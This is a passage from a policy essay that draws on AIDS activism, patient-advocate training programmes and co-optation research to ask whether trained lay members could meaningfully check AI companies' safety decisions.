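It is hard to say how much of this argument the activists won themselves, because cancer trials already used many of the looser rules and statisticians had been making similar points for years. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the government's AIDS trials, got a copy of ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in 1989. She disagreed with much of it, but some proposals seemed so sensible that she was surprised researchers weren't already following them. She invited activists into her working group of statisticians. The statisticians might eventually have prevailed on their own, but the activists were powerful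 allies at a time when patients could not wait long.

The activists also changed their minds about placebos. In 1988 some of them wrote that giving a placebo to seriously ill people was always unethical. After working with Byar and others, nearly all the treatment activists accepted placebos where no treatment was known to work. Some fellow activists thought those who had become experts were drifting away from ordinary patients.

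### What the activists changed

The government's AIDS trials loosened their entry rules and let more participants take other medicines. The share of new participants who were white fell from 82% in 1988 to 56% in 1994. The ratio of men to women fell from about 13:1 to about 5:1. Epstein credits the activists with part of this change.

Activists also made it easier to get experimental drugs outside trials. Officials had feared that nobody would volunteer for a trial if they could get the drug elsewhere. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied that trials were filling up with desperate people who would break the rules, and that people who volunteered despite having another choice would be more reliable. Jim Eigo and other New York activists developed a scheme called parallel track, which would give a drug to patients who could not join its trial. Fauci backed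 it in June 1989, which astonished colleagues in Washington. He later said that trials had still found enough participants.

Activists took longer to win committee seats. In late 1989 they burst into a meeting of the researchers who ran the trial network. Officials offered them a separate advisory group, but they insisted on seats on the committees that chose which studies to fund. In May 1990 about a thousand people protested at the National Institutes of Health, and police arrested 82 of them. Fauci eventually overruled reluctant researchers and gave 22 community representatives regular voting seats on the committees, including the executive committee.

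### Saquinavir

The activists had also pressed the FDA to approve AIDS drugs on early signs of benefit, and in 1992 the agency adopted formal rules for accelerated approval. For HIV drugs, the usual early sign was a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The first drug approved under the new rules was ddC, made by Hoffmann-La Roche. According to an account published by the Treatment Action Group, one activist with a vote at the hearing saw no evidence that ddC was safe and effective but voted to approve its use with another drug because most of the community wanted it.

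Members of ACT UP's Treatment & Data Committee set up a smaller organisation, the Treatment Action Group, in the early 1990s. Its members soon regretted some of what they had won. In *Access Versus Answers*, Harrington (1996) complains that Roche never ran the follow-up studies it had promised for ddC. In 1993, a large European trial found that early treatment with AZT raised CD4 counts without helping people live longer. Gregg Gonsalves, another member, told POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that nobody could say when patients should start AZT, switch to another drug, or stop.

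By then Roche was preparing to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, one of a new class of drugs, the protease inhibitors. In the Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994), eight activists from four organisations urged the agency's commissioner not to invite the application yet. They objected that Roche had tested the drug in too few people for too short a time, that nobody had shown CD4 counts to be a reliable guide for this class of drug, and that the planned follow-up trials were too small. They also warned that once saquinavir was approved, researchers would have to compare later drugs with it, and if saquinavir didn't work, a new drug could match it without working either.

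They proposed a large, simple trial that would compare two doses of saquinavir with a placebo in a broad range of patients, who could also take any of the older HIV drugs. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported that the trial would enroll 18,000 people and last two to five years. Activists had defended this pragmatic design for years, but this version added a placebo. In the *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* that November, Kessler (1994) called the request an "extraordinary plea".

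Roche faxed the letter to scores of other activist groups, and many were furious. Project Inform gathered support for accelerated approval from organisations around the country, and more than 40 groups presented their views at an FDA hearing in September 1994. Some from the Midwest and the South said that activists in New York and San Francisco did not represent them. Lein, by then at Project Inform, argued that the New Yorkers had lost touch with patients, while she answered hotline calls from people who wanted the drugs. Many Treatment Action Group members, however, had HIV themselves. Harrington replied that most people with HIV lacked the access to care that the most vocal activists had, and that many did not want expensive, toxic drugs with no clear evidence of benefit.

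Both sides understood the evidence but disagreed about how much uncertainty a dying person should have to accept. An AI committee with one lay seat would hear only one side of a disagreement like this.

The FDA kept accelerated approval and used it for saquinavir in late 1995. The Treatment Action Group had already said it would support such an approval on certain conditions, set out in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir* (Harrington, 1995). The main condition was that trials able to show whether the drug prolonged life had to be well under way already.

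The group had more effect on the trials than on the approval. By Harrington's account, Roche doubled one trial from 1,500 people to 3,000, and its rival Abbott adopted the group's design for testing another protease inhibitor, ritonavir. In that trial of 1,090 people, 4.8% of those on ritonavir died, compared with 8.4% of those on a placebo. Harrington was not a neutral witness, and Abbott may have had its own reasons for choosing the design. But if he is right, lay people helped produce some of the best evidence up to then on an HIV drug.

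Their opponents also had a good case. Protease inhibitors proved powerful in combination with other drugs, and withholding all of them for a study lasting several years would probably have led to many deaths.

### How expert were they?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for the ability to discuss a specialist field competently with its practitioners without being able to do their work. People acquire it largely by spending time with specialists. Collins and Evans contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself.

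In laboratory science, the activists had at most the first kind. Members of the Treatment Action Group spent time in Fauci's laboratory, but one of them, Derek Link, admitted that he couldn't "talk cell lines with the big boys". He could still tell one scientist about another's work and ask whether the two had spoken.

AIDS activists contributed to trial design. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP joined doctors and statisticians in writing a 1992 journal article that called for large, simple HIV trials. Activists also knew, as researchers did not, which trial rules patients would follow and which they would quietly break. Fauci thought activists probably had a better feel than the investigators for what would work.

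Activists found it harder to run a trial than to criticise one. In 1989 Project Inform organised its own study of Compound Q, a drug made from a Chinese cucumber, with 42 participants and no placebo group. Two participants fell into comas, and the FDA investigated. Delaney defended the study but admitted that getting answers took much longer than he had expected. A lay member of an AI committee would not need to run evaluations, so interactional expertise should be enough for most of the job.

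### What an appointed AI representative would lack

The activists' knowledge mattered partly because they could also put public pressure on officials. In October 1988 more than a thousand people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, and two weeks later a small group met officials to discuss a short list of demands. If an AI company ignores a lay representative, such as a school nurse, there will be no protest unless somebody else has organised one.

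A lay representative would also not speak for anyone whose cooperation the AI company needs. AIDS researchers could not run trials without patients, and activists could influence whether patients enrolled and followed the rules. An AI company needs customers, but it can train and test a model without the consent of the people it might harm. Epstein found that lay people had much less influence on the debate about what caused AIDS than on clinical trials, where patients were part of the experiment. Most capability evaluations are closer to laboratory work, because the people who might be harmed are not part of the experiment.

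The activists and their friends were dying, which gave them a reason to read the foot-high stack and made them hard to dismiss. The nurse faces roughly the same risk from AI as everyone else. She may judge that risk more fairly as a result, since someone who badly needs a drug may vote for it on poor evidence, as the activist at the ddC hearing did. But she also has less moral authority than the activists had, and no special knowledge of the danger.

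Time is easier to provide. Harrington studied for years, and his committee work also involved boxes of documents and four to six conference calls a month. The nurse has had a few weeks of training, but a company or government could pay her to keep learning, and a good course might reduce the years of study she needs. She could also look for allies among AI researchers who disagree about how to test models, much as the activists found allies in Byar and Ellenberg.

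The leading activists were also unusual people. Most were white, middle-class, well-educated men from communities that included many doctors and scientists. A selection panel could look for lay people with similar advantages, but that would exclude much of the public. Link described the movement's training for newcomers as "sink or swim". Epstein's account is mainly about those who succeeded, so it cannot show how many ordinary people would.

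## What have organised training courses for lay representatives achieved?

The AIDS activists mostly taught themselves. Since the 1990s, other patient groups have set up courses with teachers, assigned reading and sometimes exams. An institution that wanted competent lay members could copy one of these courses far more easily than it could copy a protest movement.

### Project LEAD and EUPATI

The National Breast Cancer Coalition (NBCC), an American campaign group, launched Project LEAD in 1995 to prepare activists for committees that make decisions about breast cancer. Kay Dickersin, a Johns Hopkins professor who had been diagnosed with the disease herself, says in The Cancer Letter's *How NBCC started Project LEAD to teach science to breast cancer patients* that the activists "didn't need to become mini-scientists" but did need "not to get snowed" by technical talk. This aim is close to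 what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

The course now lasts six days, and most days run from 8 a.m. to about 7 p.m. Scientists lecture on cell biology, genetics, epidemiology, statistics and trial design, and students learn to look for flaws in published studies. Between lectures, students work through study questions in small groups, each with a scientist and a mentor who has already taken the course. They also work on case studies and start reading a month ahead, according to Tregear's *Educating Patient Advocates to be Involved in Research*.

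More than 2,500 people have graduated from the course, according to NBCC's *Project LEAD*. Applicants need two letters of recommendation, and NBCC wants people who are already active in a breast cancer organisation. Teaching and meals are free, but students pay for their own travel and hotel unless they get a scholarship. The sponsors include the drug companies Eli Lilly, Amgen and Novartis.

EUPATI, the European Patients' Academy on Therapeutic Innovation, offers a longer patient-expert course. Patient organisations, universities and drug companies set up the academy in 2012. The course takes 12 to 14 months and follows a medicine from the laboratory to the decision on whether a health system should pay for it. EUPATI's *Patient Expert Training Programme Guidelines* for 2026–27 list 28 short online courses, each with a test on which students must score at least 70%. Students also attend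 two four-day events and a session on how to criticise a clinical trial plan. They pay €270 for the online courses and €160 towards catering, plus travel and accommodation for one of the events.

EUPATI seems to have chosen its early students through a rigorous application process, but it now accepts people with good English in the order they register. *Evaluating Our Impact* reports more than 512 graduates. EUPATI's national branches also run their own courses, which range in length from 12 hours in Sweden to 250 hours of online study plus eight training days (*Our Impact*, 2024).

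### Do people learn enough?

Most evaluations of such courses measure how students rate their own knowledge. *Development and implementation of a science training course for breast cancer activists* (Dickersin, Braun and colleagues, 2001) reported that Project LEAD students became more confident and better at judging studies, but it relied on course evaluations and did not follow graduates onto committees. *The Impact of a Community Partner Research Training Program* describes a five-week course on cancer research in Philadelphia, whose organisers chose 18 of 36 applicants. The students' median rating of their own knowledge rose from 2 to 4 out of 5, but only 10 of the 18 completed the follow-up survey.

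Confidence helps, since a lay member who is afraid to speak will not change anything, but a confident member can still misread a table. *Development, implementation and evaluation of an online course on evidence-based healthcare* also found that students grew more confident, but left the effect on their later work for future research.

The best test of participants' knowledge comes from Germany. Berger, Steckelberg and colleagues ran 14 one-week courses in Hamburg between 2002 and 2005 for 161 people with no previous training in the subject, and reported on them in *Training of patient and consumer representatives in the basic competencies of evidence-based medicine* (2010). The courses taught people to turn a medical worry into a question that research can answer, search for studies, judge them, and explain the results to patients. One lesson used the example of hormone therapy for menopausal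 women, which had looked beneficial in observational studies until controlled trials produced different results.

At the end of the course, participants took a test with tasks such as finding a trial's main outcome and calculating from the raw numbers how many people a doctor would have to treat for one to benefit. The 123 people whose results counted averaged 14.7 out of 19.5. University students in health sciences averaged 14.4 after a similar course. Representatives of self-help groups, who were the closest to ordinary lay people, averaged 13.6, while professional patient advocates averaged 15.8.

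Berger and colleagues didn't test the lay students beforehand because the test took about four hours, so the students could have known much of the material already. But 22 of the university students took the test before their course and averaged only 4.8, which rose to 13.5 afterwards. The lay students probably started at a similar level, so most of their final score was probably due to the teaching.

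Selection may still explain why they learned so much in a week. Of the 161, 71% had a higher-education degree, and about 60% worked as counsellors or patient advocates. All had volunteered to study scientific papers, including some in English. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their students weren't entirely lay and that other patients would need a simpler course. A school nurse, who has professional training, would fit in well with this group, but someone who left school at 16 might not.

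People who drop out can also make a course look better than it is. *Engaging Patient Advocates to Reduce Breast Cancer Disparities* describes an online course for American women of colour that enrolled 170 people. The researchers could analyse only the 107 who had completed the assessments and agreed to take part.

Six months after the Hamburg courses, the researchers interviewed 129 of the students. About a third said they had used none of their new skills, while 16% were using nearly all of them. Some members of self-help groups had found no opportunity to use the skills, and several had asked doctors critical questions and been discouraged by the response.

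### Do graduates get seats?

EUPATI surveyed its graduates six to nine months after they finished. The share who advised a regulator had doubled, according to its *IMI1 Final Project Report*.

| Role | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Leading a patient organisation | 62% | 71% |
| Advising a drug company | 13% | 44% |
| Advising a regulator | 21% | 42% |
| Advising a body that decides which treatments to pay for | 4% | 8% |

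These percentages must be based on a small number of people. EUPATI had 96 graduates by then, from two cohorts, and the second had only just finished, so the survey can only have covered the first. If that cohort had about half the graduates, the doubling means about ten more people advising a regulator.

EUPATI reported no comparison group, such as applicants it had turned down. People who commit to 14 months of study on how medicines are developed probably already intend to advise somebody, and most of these students were leading patient organisations before they started. The European Medicines Agency was also involving more patients each year, so it might have invited some of the students anyway. The course may still have helped, since a regulator may well look for people with a recognised certificate, and students may have met officials through the course who could invite them.

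A later study, summarised in EUPATI's *Creating Change*, drew on surveys and interviews with more than 140 graduates. The graduates reported a better grasp of technical language, more contacts and more invitations to join projects. Some saw themselves as mediators between patients and medicine developers, a different job from checking the developers' work. The largest rise in the earlier survey was in advice to drug companies, which had helped create the academy. None of this evidence shows whether trained people changed any decisions.

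### Lay reviewers on scientific panels

The best evidence on what lay people do once they join a panel comes from the US Defense Department. Congress gives the department money for breast cancer research, and panels of scientists score the proposals. In 1995 the department added breast cancer survivors with experience of advocacy, whom it called consumers, to these panels as full voting members.

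The programme chose its lay reviewers carefully. A breast cancer organisation had to nominate each candidate, and staff then ranked the candidates on their résumés and personal statements, according to *Consumer Inclusion in Breast Cancer Scientific Peer Review Panels*, a summary from CDMRP, the office that runs the programme. CDMRP also explained the process to new reviewers, and later put a new and an experienced lay reviewer together on each panel. Project LEAD graduates now serve on these panels, but the course only began in 1995, so many of the first lay reviewers had probably not taken it.

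In *Quantitative Impact of Including Consumers in the Scientific Review of Breast Cancer Research Proposals*, Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues (2002) analysed the scores that 85 lay reviewers and 638 scientists gave to 2,190 proposals in one year. They recalculated each final score without the lay votes. The score stayed the same for 76.2% of the proposals, while the lay votes had improved it for 15.2% and worsened it for 8.6%. In all but 13 cases the difference was at most 0.1, on a scale from 1.0 (outstanding) to 5.0 (acceptable).

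There were few lay reviewers, which limited how much their votes could change scores. An average panel had about 15 scientists and two lay reviewers, so lay votes made up about 12% of a score. If the final scores were rounded to one decimal place, a change in 24% of them implies an average shift of about 0.024 before rounding. The lay reviewers' average would then typically have differed from the scientists' by about 0.2 points. Even with half the seats, lay reviewers would have moved a typical score by only about 0.1. This rough estimate suggests that the two groups mostly agreed.

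A change of 0.1 can matter to a proposal close to the funding line. The recalculation also removes the lay reviewers' votes but not the effect of their comments on the scientists' votes. If a survivor persuaded the scientists that women would never agree to join a proposed study, all the votes would have moved together, and the analysis would have shown no lay influence. For the same reason, it can't show whether the survivors reached their scores independently or followed the scientists.

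In surveys from the same year, reported in *Benefits and Drawbacks of Including Consumer Reviewers in the Scientific Merit Review* (Andejeski, Breslau and colleagues, 2002), both groups initially doubted that the survivors were well enough prepared. The survivors worried that the scientists wouldn't take them seriously, and the scientists feared that lay votes would affect the scores. Afterwards, 84% of scientists and 98% of lay reviewers said that having lay members was beneficial. The scientists may have been pleased partly because the survivors had so little effect.

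Another American funder, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), recorded its reviewers' scores both before and after they met. *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, by Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, covers 1,312 applications from 2013 to 2015, reviewed by 254 scientists, 139 patients and 142 others, such as carers and clinicians. Before the discussion, patients scored applications more generously than scientists did, averaging 4.2 against 4.9 on a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Afterwards, the groups' scores were closer together, and every group had changed its overall score on more than half of the applications.

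PCORI asked only the scientists to rate technical merit. Those ratings were the best predictor of everyone's final scores, including the patients', so patients probably deferred to the scientists on technical questions. But applications were more likely to win funding if patients had rated them highly beforehand for their potential to improve care. The patients may have persuaded the panel, or they may have recognised good applications that the scientists would have favoured anyway. Most of Forsythe's team worked for PCORI, which had an interest in showing that its system was effective.

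In PCORI's first funding round, scientists scored all 480 applications, and then a mixed panel reviewed the best of them. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, reports that only 13 of the final top 25 had been in the scientists' original top 25. All the reviewers had compulsory training, online and at a one-day meeting. But the mixed panel included 59 scientists as well as 21 patients and 31 others, and expert reviewers often disagree. In a Canadian study covered by the same review, two groups of experienced researchers ranked the same 32 proposals and agreed only weakly on which ones to fund. A second panel of scientists alone might therefore have reordered PCORI's list too.

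### Seats without compulsory training

The EMA doesn't require training for the patients who comment on companies' trial plans. They must declare competing interests and read English well enough to follow the documents. Murphy and colleagues describe a course on how companies develop medicines as "beneficial but not a pre-requisite". The agency offers online material and occasional training days, and its staff help each patient individually and point out the questions where a patient's view would be useful.

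According to staff, these patients still changed about a fifth of the letters of advice, probably because the agency asked them about life with their disease, which they already knew. Training might even make it harder for patients to draw on that experience. *Exploring the impact of providing evidence-based medicine training to service users* (Gibson, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) reports a worry among supporters of patient involvement that an emphasis on trial evidence pushes patients' own experience aside. The nurse on an AI committee would depend much more on her training than these patients did.

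Gauld (2019), in *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany*, interviewed 32 people, including 10 members of the German committee that advises on which medicines pharmacies may sell without a prescription. The committee members wanted to hear from patients or consumers but thought lay people would find the scientific discussions too difficult. No lay person sat on the committee, so its members were predicting how one would cope. The representative of a patient organisation worried instead about how to find one person who could speak about so many conditions.

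The committee's specialists had trouble with unfamiliar subjects too. The committee also covers animal medicines, and one voting member said of drugs for snakes and fish, "I have no idea what to vote for." Some interviewees doubted that all the members had read the applications properly. Since the committee tolerates these gaps among its experts, it has a weak case for excluding lay people on the grounds that they would not understand everything. The Hamburg results suggest that motivated lay people can learn in a week to read a trial report, although a trial report is only part of what such a committee considers.

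### What makes a course work?

No study described here randomly assigned people to different kinds of training or compared the decisions of trained and untrained lay members, so the evidence about the effects of particular course features is weak.

A week seems enough to teach well-educated volunteers how to read a clinical trial. It is unclear how much more they would gain from a year. EUPATI could find out by giving the same test to graduates of its 12-hour and 250-hour national courses.

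Nearly all the courses use real cases. Students in Hamburg analysed published studies, and EUPATI's students criticise a trial plan. This makes sense because committee members do much the same work, and the AIDS activists learned that way too. But since the courses all do it, nobody can compare their results with those of a course that doesn't.

Project LEAD and the Defense Department both use mentors, who can explain which questions are worth asking and reassure newcomers that the specialists are sometimes confused too. The department's study of scores dates from 1995, when the department had no experienced lay reviewers to act as mentors, so the study provides no evidence on whether mentoring improves lay reviewers' judgement.

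Briefing before a meeting has slightly more direct support. Murphy and colleagues found that patients seemed better prepared when EMA staff had contacted them beforehand. However, few patients had gone without such contact, and the staff were often judging the results of their own briefings. Briefing is cheap, and an AI committee could easily try it. Someone other than the company's staff would need to do the briefing, or the nurse would learn about each model from the people she was supposed to question.

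The mix of students may also matter. *Does a consumer training work?* describes an Italian course that excluded people with a professional healthcare background because they might have influenced the group discussions. A course for lay members of AI committees could exclude software engineers for the same reason.

People without a technical background can already take introductory courses on AI. The University of Helsinki helped create Elements of AI, a free online course, and BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, has run courses on AI governance with set readings and small discussion groups. Such a course could give the nurse the vocabulary she needs, but a certificate would not show that she could judge a company's safety case. To check this, examiners could adapt the Hamburg test by giving students a real evaluation report before and after the course and asking them what the testers measured,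 what they left out, and whether the results support the company's conclusion.

Tregear lists two difficulties in running Project LEAD that would be worse for an AI course. One is keeping the material up to date, since AI companies change their models and tests much faster than cancer researchers change how they run trials. The other is finding places where graduates can use their training. Six months after the Hamburg courses, a third of the people interviewed were using nothing they had learned, and an AI course would have almost no seats to offer its graduates.

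## How do lay representatives come to serve those they should check?

EUPATI's graduates took on several kinds of advisory work, and advice to drug companies grew the most. This is not improper, since companies can learn a lot from patients. But representatives who are supposed to check an institution or an industry sometimes end up serving it, a process called co-optation.

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined it as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to ward off threats to the organisation. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. Its leaders promised to work with local people instead of imposing plans from Washington. Selznick found two versions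 of co-optation in the Tennessee Valley.

The TVA ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to a powerful lobby for better-off farmers. The colleges gave the agency political support and gained real influence over its policies. Selznick called this informal co-optation, because neither side announced it. The TVA also worked with local associations of ordinary farmers, who helped to choose demonstration farms and distribute fertiliser. These farmers did some of the agency's work and lent it their reputation, but they set little policy. This is formal co-optation, in which an organisation shares the burdens and public symbols of power but keeps the power itself.

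The colleges got a say because they could have caused the TVA serious trouble. A school nurse on an AI company's review committee could cause very little trouble, so the company would have no obvious reason to offer her more than the farmers got.

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranked the ways officials involved residents by how much power the residents got. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

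| Rung, from the bottom | What citizens get | What it might look like at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support | A public panel that meets only to hear the company's plans |
| Therapy | Treatment for their supposed faults | Classes to calm people who object to a release |
| Informing | Facts, with no way to reply | A published safety report |
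| Consultation | A chance to give their opinions | A survey before a release |
| Placation | A few seats, without enough votes to win | The nurse on a nine-person committee |
| Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules neither side can change alone | No release until the company and the lay members have settled their differences |
| Delegated power | A majority of seats, or a veto | A committee on which lay members outnumber the company's people |
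| Citizen control | Full charge of a programme | A public body that runs the safety tests itself |

Arnstein meant the ladder to be provocative and admitted that it was a simplification. It also measures only power, so a lay majority that the company had picked, or that could not follow the evidence, would rank near the top and still be a poor check.

### Money

Money is the easiest influence to trace, and the best figures on it cover the FDA's lay members. Kanter and Mankowitz studied the 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives who attended 234 voting meetings on drugs from 2013 to 2022. They searched for advocacy organisations in which each person was active in the year of the meeting, for example as a founder or board member. They then checked whether drug companies had given those organisations money that year.

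At 38% of the meetings, at least one lay member was active in an organisation that drug companies helped to fund. At 11%, the organisation had received money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. Consumer representatives had these ties as well as patients. On the committee for nervous-system drugs, 89% of meetings included a consumer representative with such a tie. One or two people could account for this figure, since only 39 people filled the consumer seat across all the committees.

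Members often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. Even when they did, the public had no official way to learn who funded the organisation. The FDA may have known more. Members are supposed to report such ties on a form, but the relevant section, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't explicitly mention advocacy organisations. The FDA treats these ties as an "appearance issue", which doesn't require the member to withdraw, and it can issue a waiver that lets the member take part. It issues these waivers at 27% of meetings and has never published them.

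The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that an organisation had no drug-company donors if they could find none. But a board member of a large charity may hardly notice one donation among hundreds. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes, which they call "a separate question".

Other research suggests that the kind of tie matters. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with a financial interest only in the company under review had about one and a half times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting yes, these ratios would raise that chance to about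 69% and 88%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with none.

Most of those members were specialists with direct financial interests, whereas lay members' ties are usually through an organisation. The closest evidence on such ties is a study of "appearance" conflicts and committee votes from 2008 to 2014, which CSPI (2024), a consumer advocacy group, described to the FDA. The study found no link between the conflicts and votes, but it was too small to rule one out, and CSPI still wants the FDA to publish these conflicts.

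Speakers at the FDA's public hearings who have financial ties to industry are more likely to support a drug's approval. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. In one, on hearings about anaesthetics and painkillers, speakers who disclosed a conflict of interest had six times the odds of supporting approval, though the margin of error was very wide, from 1.3 times to nearly 29. In another, on cancer drugs, no speaker who opposed approval reported a financial tie to the drug's maker.

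The companies' money may have mattered mainly because it helped more satisfied patients attend, not because it changed speakers' minds. In the testimonies that Leah Rand and colleagues analysed, almost every patient or relative with experience of the drug supported it. Unless companies had paid for nearly all of them to attend, the unpaid speakers must have been almost as favourable as the paid ones.

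Patient organisations have the same problem. Khabsa and colleagues reviewed studies of their funding and found that the median share reporting industry money was 62% in questionnaire surveys and 75% in studies of the organisations' websites. Among organisations known to receive such money, a median of 29% acknowledged it on their websites. But companies tend to support groups whose interests already overlap with theirs. Eli Lilly gave 94% of its patient-group grants to organisations covering the three areas of medicine that produced 87% of its American sales. A group that already wants wider access to a drug may attract the manufacturer's money without changing its position.

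Khabsa and colleagues say it is unclear how funding affects organisations' views. In a study of breast cancer screening, every group that took industry money presented biased information, while the groups that refused it questioned the value of screening. A Canadian study found no link between funding and groups' views on which drugs provinces should pay for, but 87% of the submissions there declared industry funding, so the researchers had few unfunded groups to compare.

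In an extreme case of this influence, the American Pain Foundation got 90% of its 2010 funding from drug and device companies. It played down the harms of opioid painkillers and backed the industry in court, then closed in 2012 after a Senate committee asked about its finances. Professional training doesn't seem to protect people from such influence either. International Business Times' *Cochrane review finds drug industry payments and promotion may influence prescribing volume* (2026) reports that a review of 93 studies linked companies' payments and promotion to more prescribing by doctors, higher costs and possibly less suitable treatment.

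If an AI company paid the nurse's fee, her financial tie to the company would be more direct than those Kanter and Mankowitz counted. It would also resemble the exclusive ties that were associated with favourable votes in the 2014 study.

### Choosing agreeable people

An institution doesn't need to influence a representative who already agrees with it. In June 2026, the Associated Press reported that the FDA had put experts who promote peptides on a panel that would consider easing restrictions on the drugs. Peptides are unapproved but popular with followers of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). These panelists were experts, but an institution could fill a lay seat the same way.

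Selection can also favour agreeable people unintentionally. *Engaging patients to improve quality of care*, a systematic review, warns that recruitment by healthcare providers can introduce bias and that volunteers tend to be confident patients with fewer symptoms or family duties. Arnstein reports that the federal housing department found a similar pattern in Model Cities in 1968. The residents who took part came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent revealed little about what unemployed, young or more militant residents wanted. An AI company that interviewed ten candidates and chose the most "constructive" might sincerely believe it had picked the best one.

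Consumer groups accuse the FDA of poor selection too. At a listening session, the Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition said that very few consumer representatives met the agency's criteria, which include a record of work for consumers or the public interest. Public interest groups also complained that some of the seats were vacant, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. These groups have a stake in the matter because they want the seats for their own people, but the vacancies are easy to verify. In September, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide drive to recruit more scientists and consumer representatives. More applicants will help only if the officials who choose them are willing to appoint critics.

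*Patient, Public, Consumer, and Community Engagement* defends well-connected health representatives against a critic who calls them "consucrats". It accepts that they are not average citizens but argues that someone professionals already respect may be better able to push back. That seems right for a representative who has other sources of income and standing, but it is less convincing for one whose standing depends on the institution's invitations. *Patient family advisors' perspectives on engagement in health-care quality improvement initiatives* quotes a description of patient involvement as "in the gift" of health services, which decide whether to invite patients and on what terms.

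### Depending on the institution for facts

A lay member who knows only what an institution's staff have told her can reach the conclusion the institution wants, even if she is independent in every other way. Arnstein recounts a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, at which elected residents discussed where to put six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the city planned four for the white part and two for the black part. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about available land and costs per square foot. Most residents plainly didn't understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers knew of fairer options that the city could have afforded.

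Nobody had bribed these residents, and they had raised the right objection, but they lacked someone of their own who could point out that the official's answer was incomplete. The 1968 federal study found that many Model Cities residents didn't know they could refuse technical help from city staff they distrusted. Some attended three to five meetings a week but received only superficial information or none.

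An AI company might run hundreds of tests and give a nurse serving as a lay representative a 20-page summary. Every statement in it could be true, and she still wouldn't know about a test the company had stopped early. The FDA's lay members are better off because they get the agency's review of a drug as well as the company's account. An outside auditor could give the nurse a second account, but under the White House Accord the company hires the auditor.

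### Learning to think like an insider

Training would help the nurse notice such gaps, but it might also teach her to see the evidence as the company does. *EUPATI and Patients in Medicines Research and Development* describes this dilemma, which Ives and colleagues had earlier called a paradox of patient and public involvement. Institutions want lay people for their outside view, but lay people need training to contribute much, and as they become more expert, their view may be "tamed" until it matches the professionals'. *Whose voices?*, which is about patients who help plan local health services, cites a similar "Catch-22", in which representatives must be ordinary to speak for their community, but ordinary people cannot represent it effectively.

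Some people who work with lay representatives say they have seen this happen. In *A little more conversation please?*, an interview study of researchers and patients involved in clinical trials, one lead researcher said that experienced contributors get "less and less like the population the more engaged they become". In *Exploring the Relationship (and Power Dynamic) Between Researchers and Public Partners*, a researcher described training as teaching patients to fit into an existing structure, and a public member wondered whether it was meant to turn them into "mini medics". The panel in *Early-career researchers' views on ethical dimensions of patient engagement in research* worried most about long service, because researchers keep inviting back the same few patients, who come to resemble the researchers.

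Lay members may also censor themselves. Those interviewed for *Epistemic justice in public involvement and engagement* said they had learned to tell only the relevant parts of their stories, and one tried not to "talk about Bob's cat". Most committees would welcome this, but at an AI company the staff would usually decide what is relevant. If they treated the risks of a rushed schedule as outside the committee's remit, the nurse might stop raising those risks without having changed her mind about them.

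All this evidence consists of impressions. Interviews cannot show whether training changed anyone's judgement, and researchers may call a patient "professional" because she has started asking harder questions. The researchers also complained about inexperienced contributors. One researcher recalled a patient who was preoccupied with getting better treatment for themselves.

A critic named Staley answers the paradox by arguing that lay people's knowledge complements the experts'. Patients know which research would help them and what would make a trial bearable, and they still know it after a course on statistics. The reply works less well for the nurse, who has no comparable experience of frontier AI to bring to her training.

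A better reply is that people often need expertise to disagree. *Co-producing public involvement training with members of the public and research organisations* cites evidence that training can make lay contributors confident enough to be critical. The AIDS activists are a stronger example. Some of their allies thought expertise was drawing them away from ordinary patients, but the activists could not have written their letter against early approval of saquinavir without the insiders' methods. In the FDA voting record, members who had attended more meetings were more likely to vote no, which gives some reason to doubt that long service makes people compliant.

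The activists had learned their standards of evidence largely from people who weren't selling saquinavir, which may be the most useful detail for an AI course. An AI company's engineers could teach the nurse to read a capability evaluation, but they would probably also pass on their sense of what is normal, such as how many unfinished tests are acceptable before a release. Independent researchers have their own habits and loyalties, but less reason to want a particular model released.

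### Lending a name to a decision

A company can benefit from the nurse's presence even if she remains independent. Arnstein describes committees in American cities that were supposed to protect black residents from urban renewal but "functioned mostly as letterheads", which officials displayed to promote their plans. In New Haven, officials faced an angry meeting of residents who had not helped to write a funding proposal. The officials asked for a show of hands on each part, beginning with who favoured a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. They offered the show of hands as proof of participation.

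*Mapping key issues and useful theory* links the growth of public involvement in Britain to a loss of confidence in public bodies after the crises of the 1980s. It argues that involvement appeared to answer the public's concerns while limiting the public's actual influence. This is an interpretation of history, and officials can want both legitimacy and good advice. Some companies have gone further. Khabsa and colleagues cite research on tobacco, alcohol and food companies that set up supposedly grassroots groups to oppose laws and taxes.

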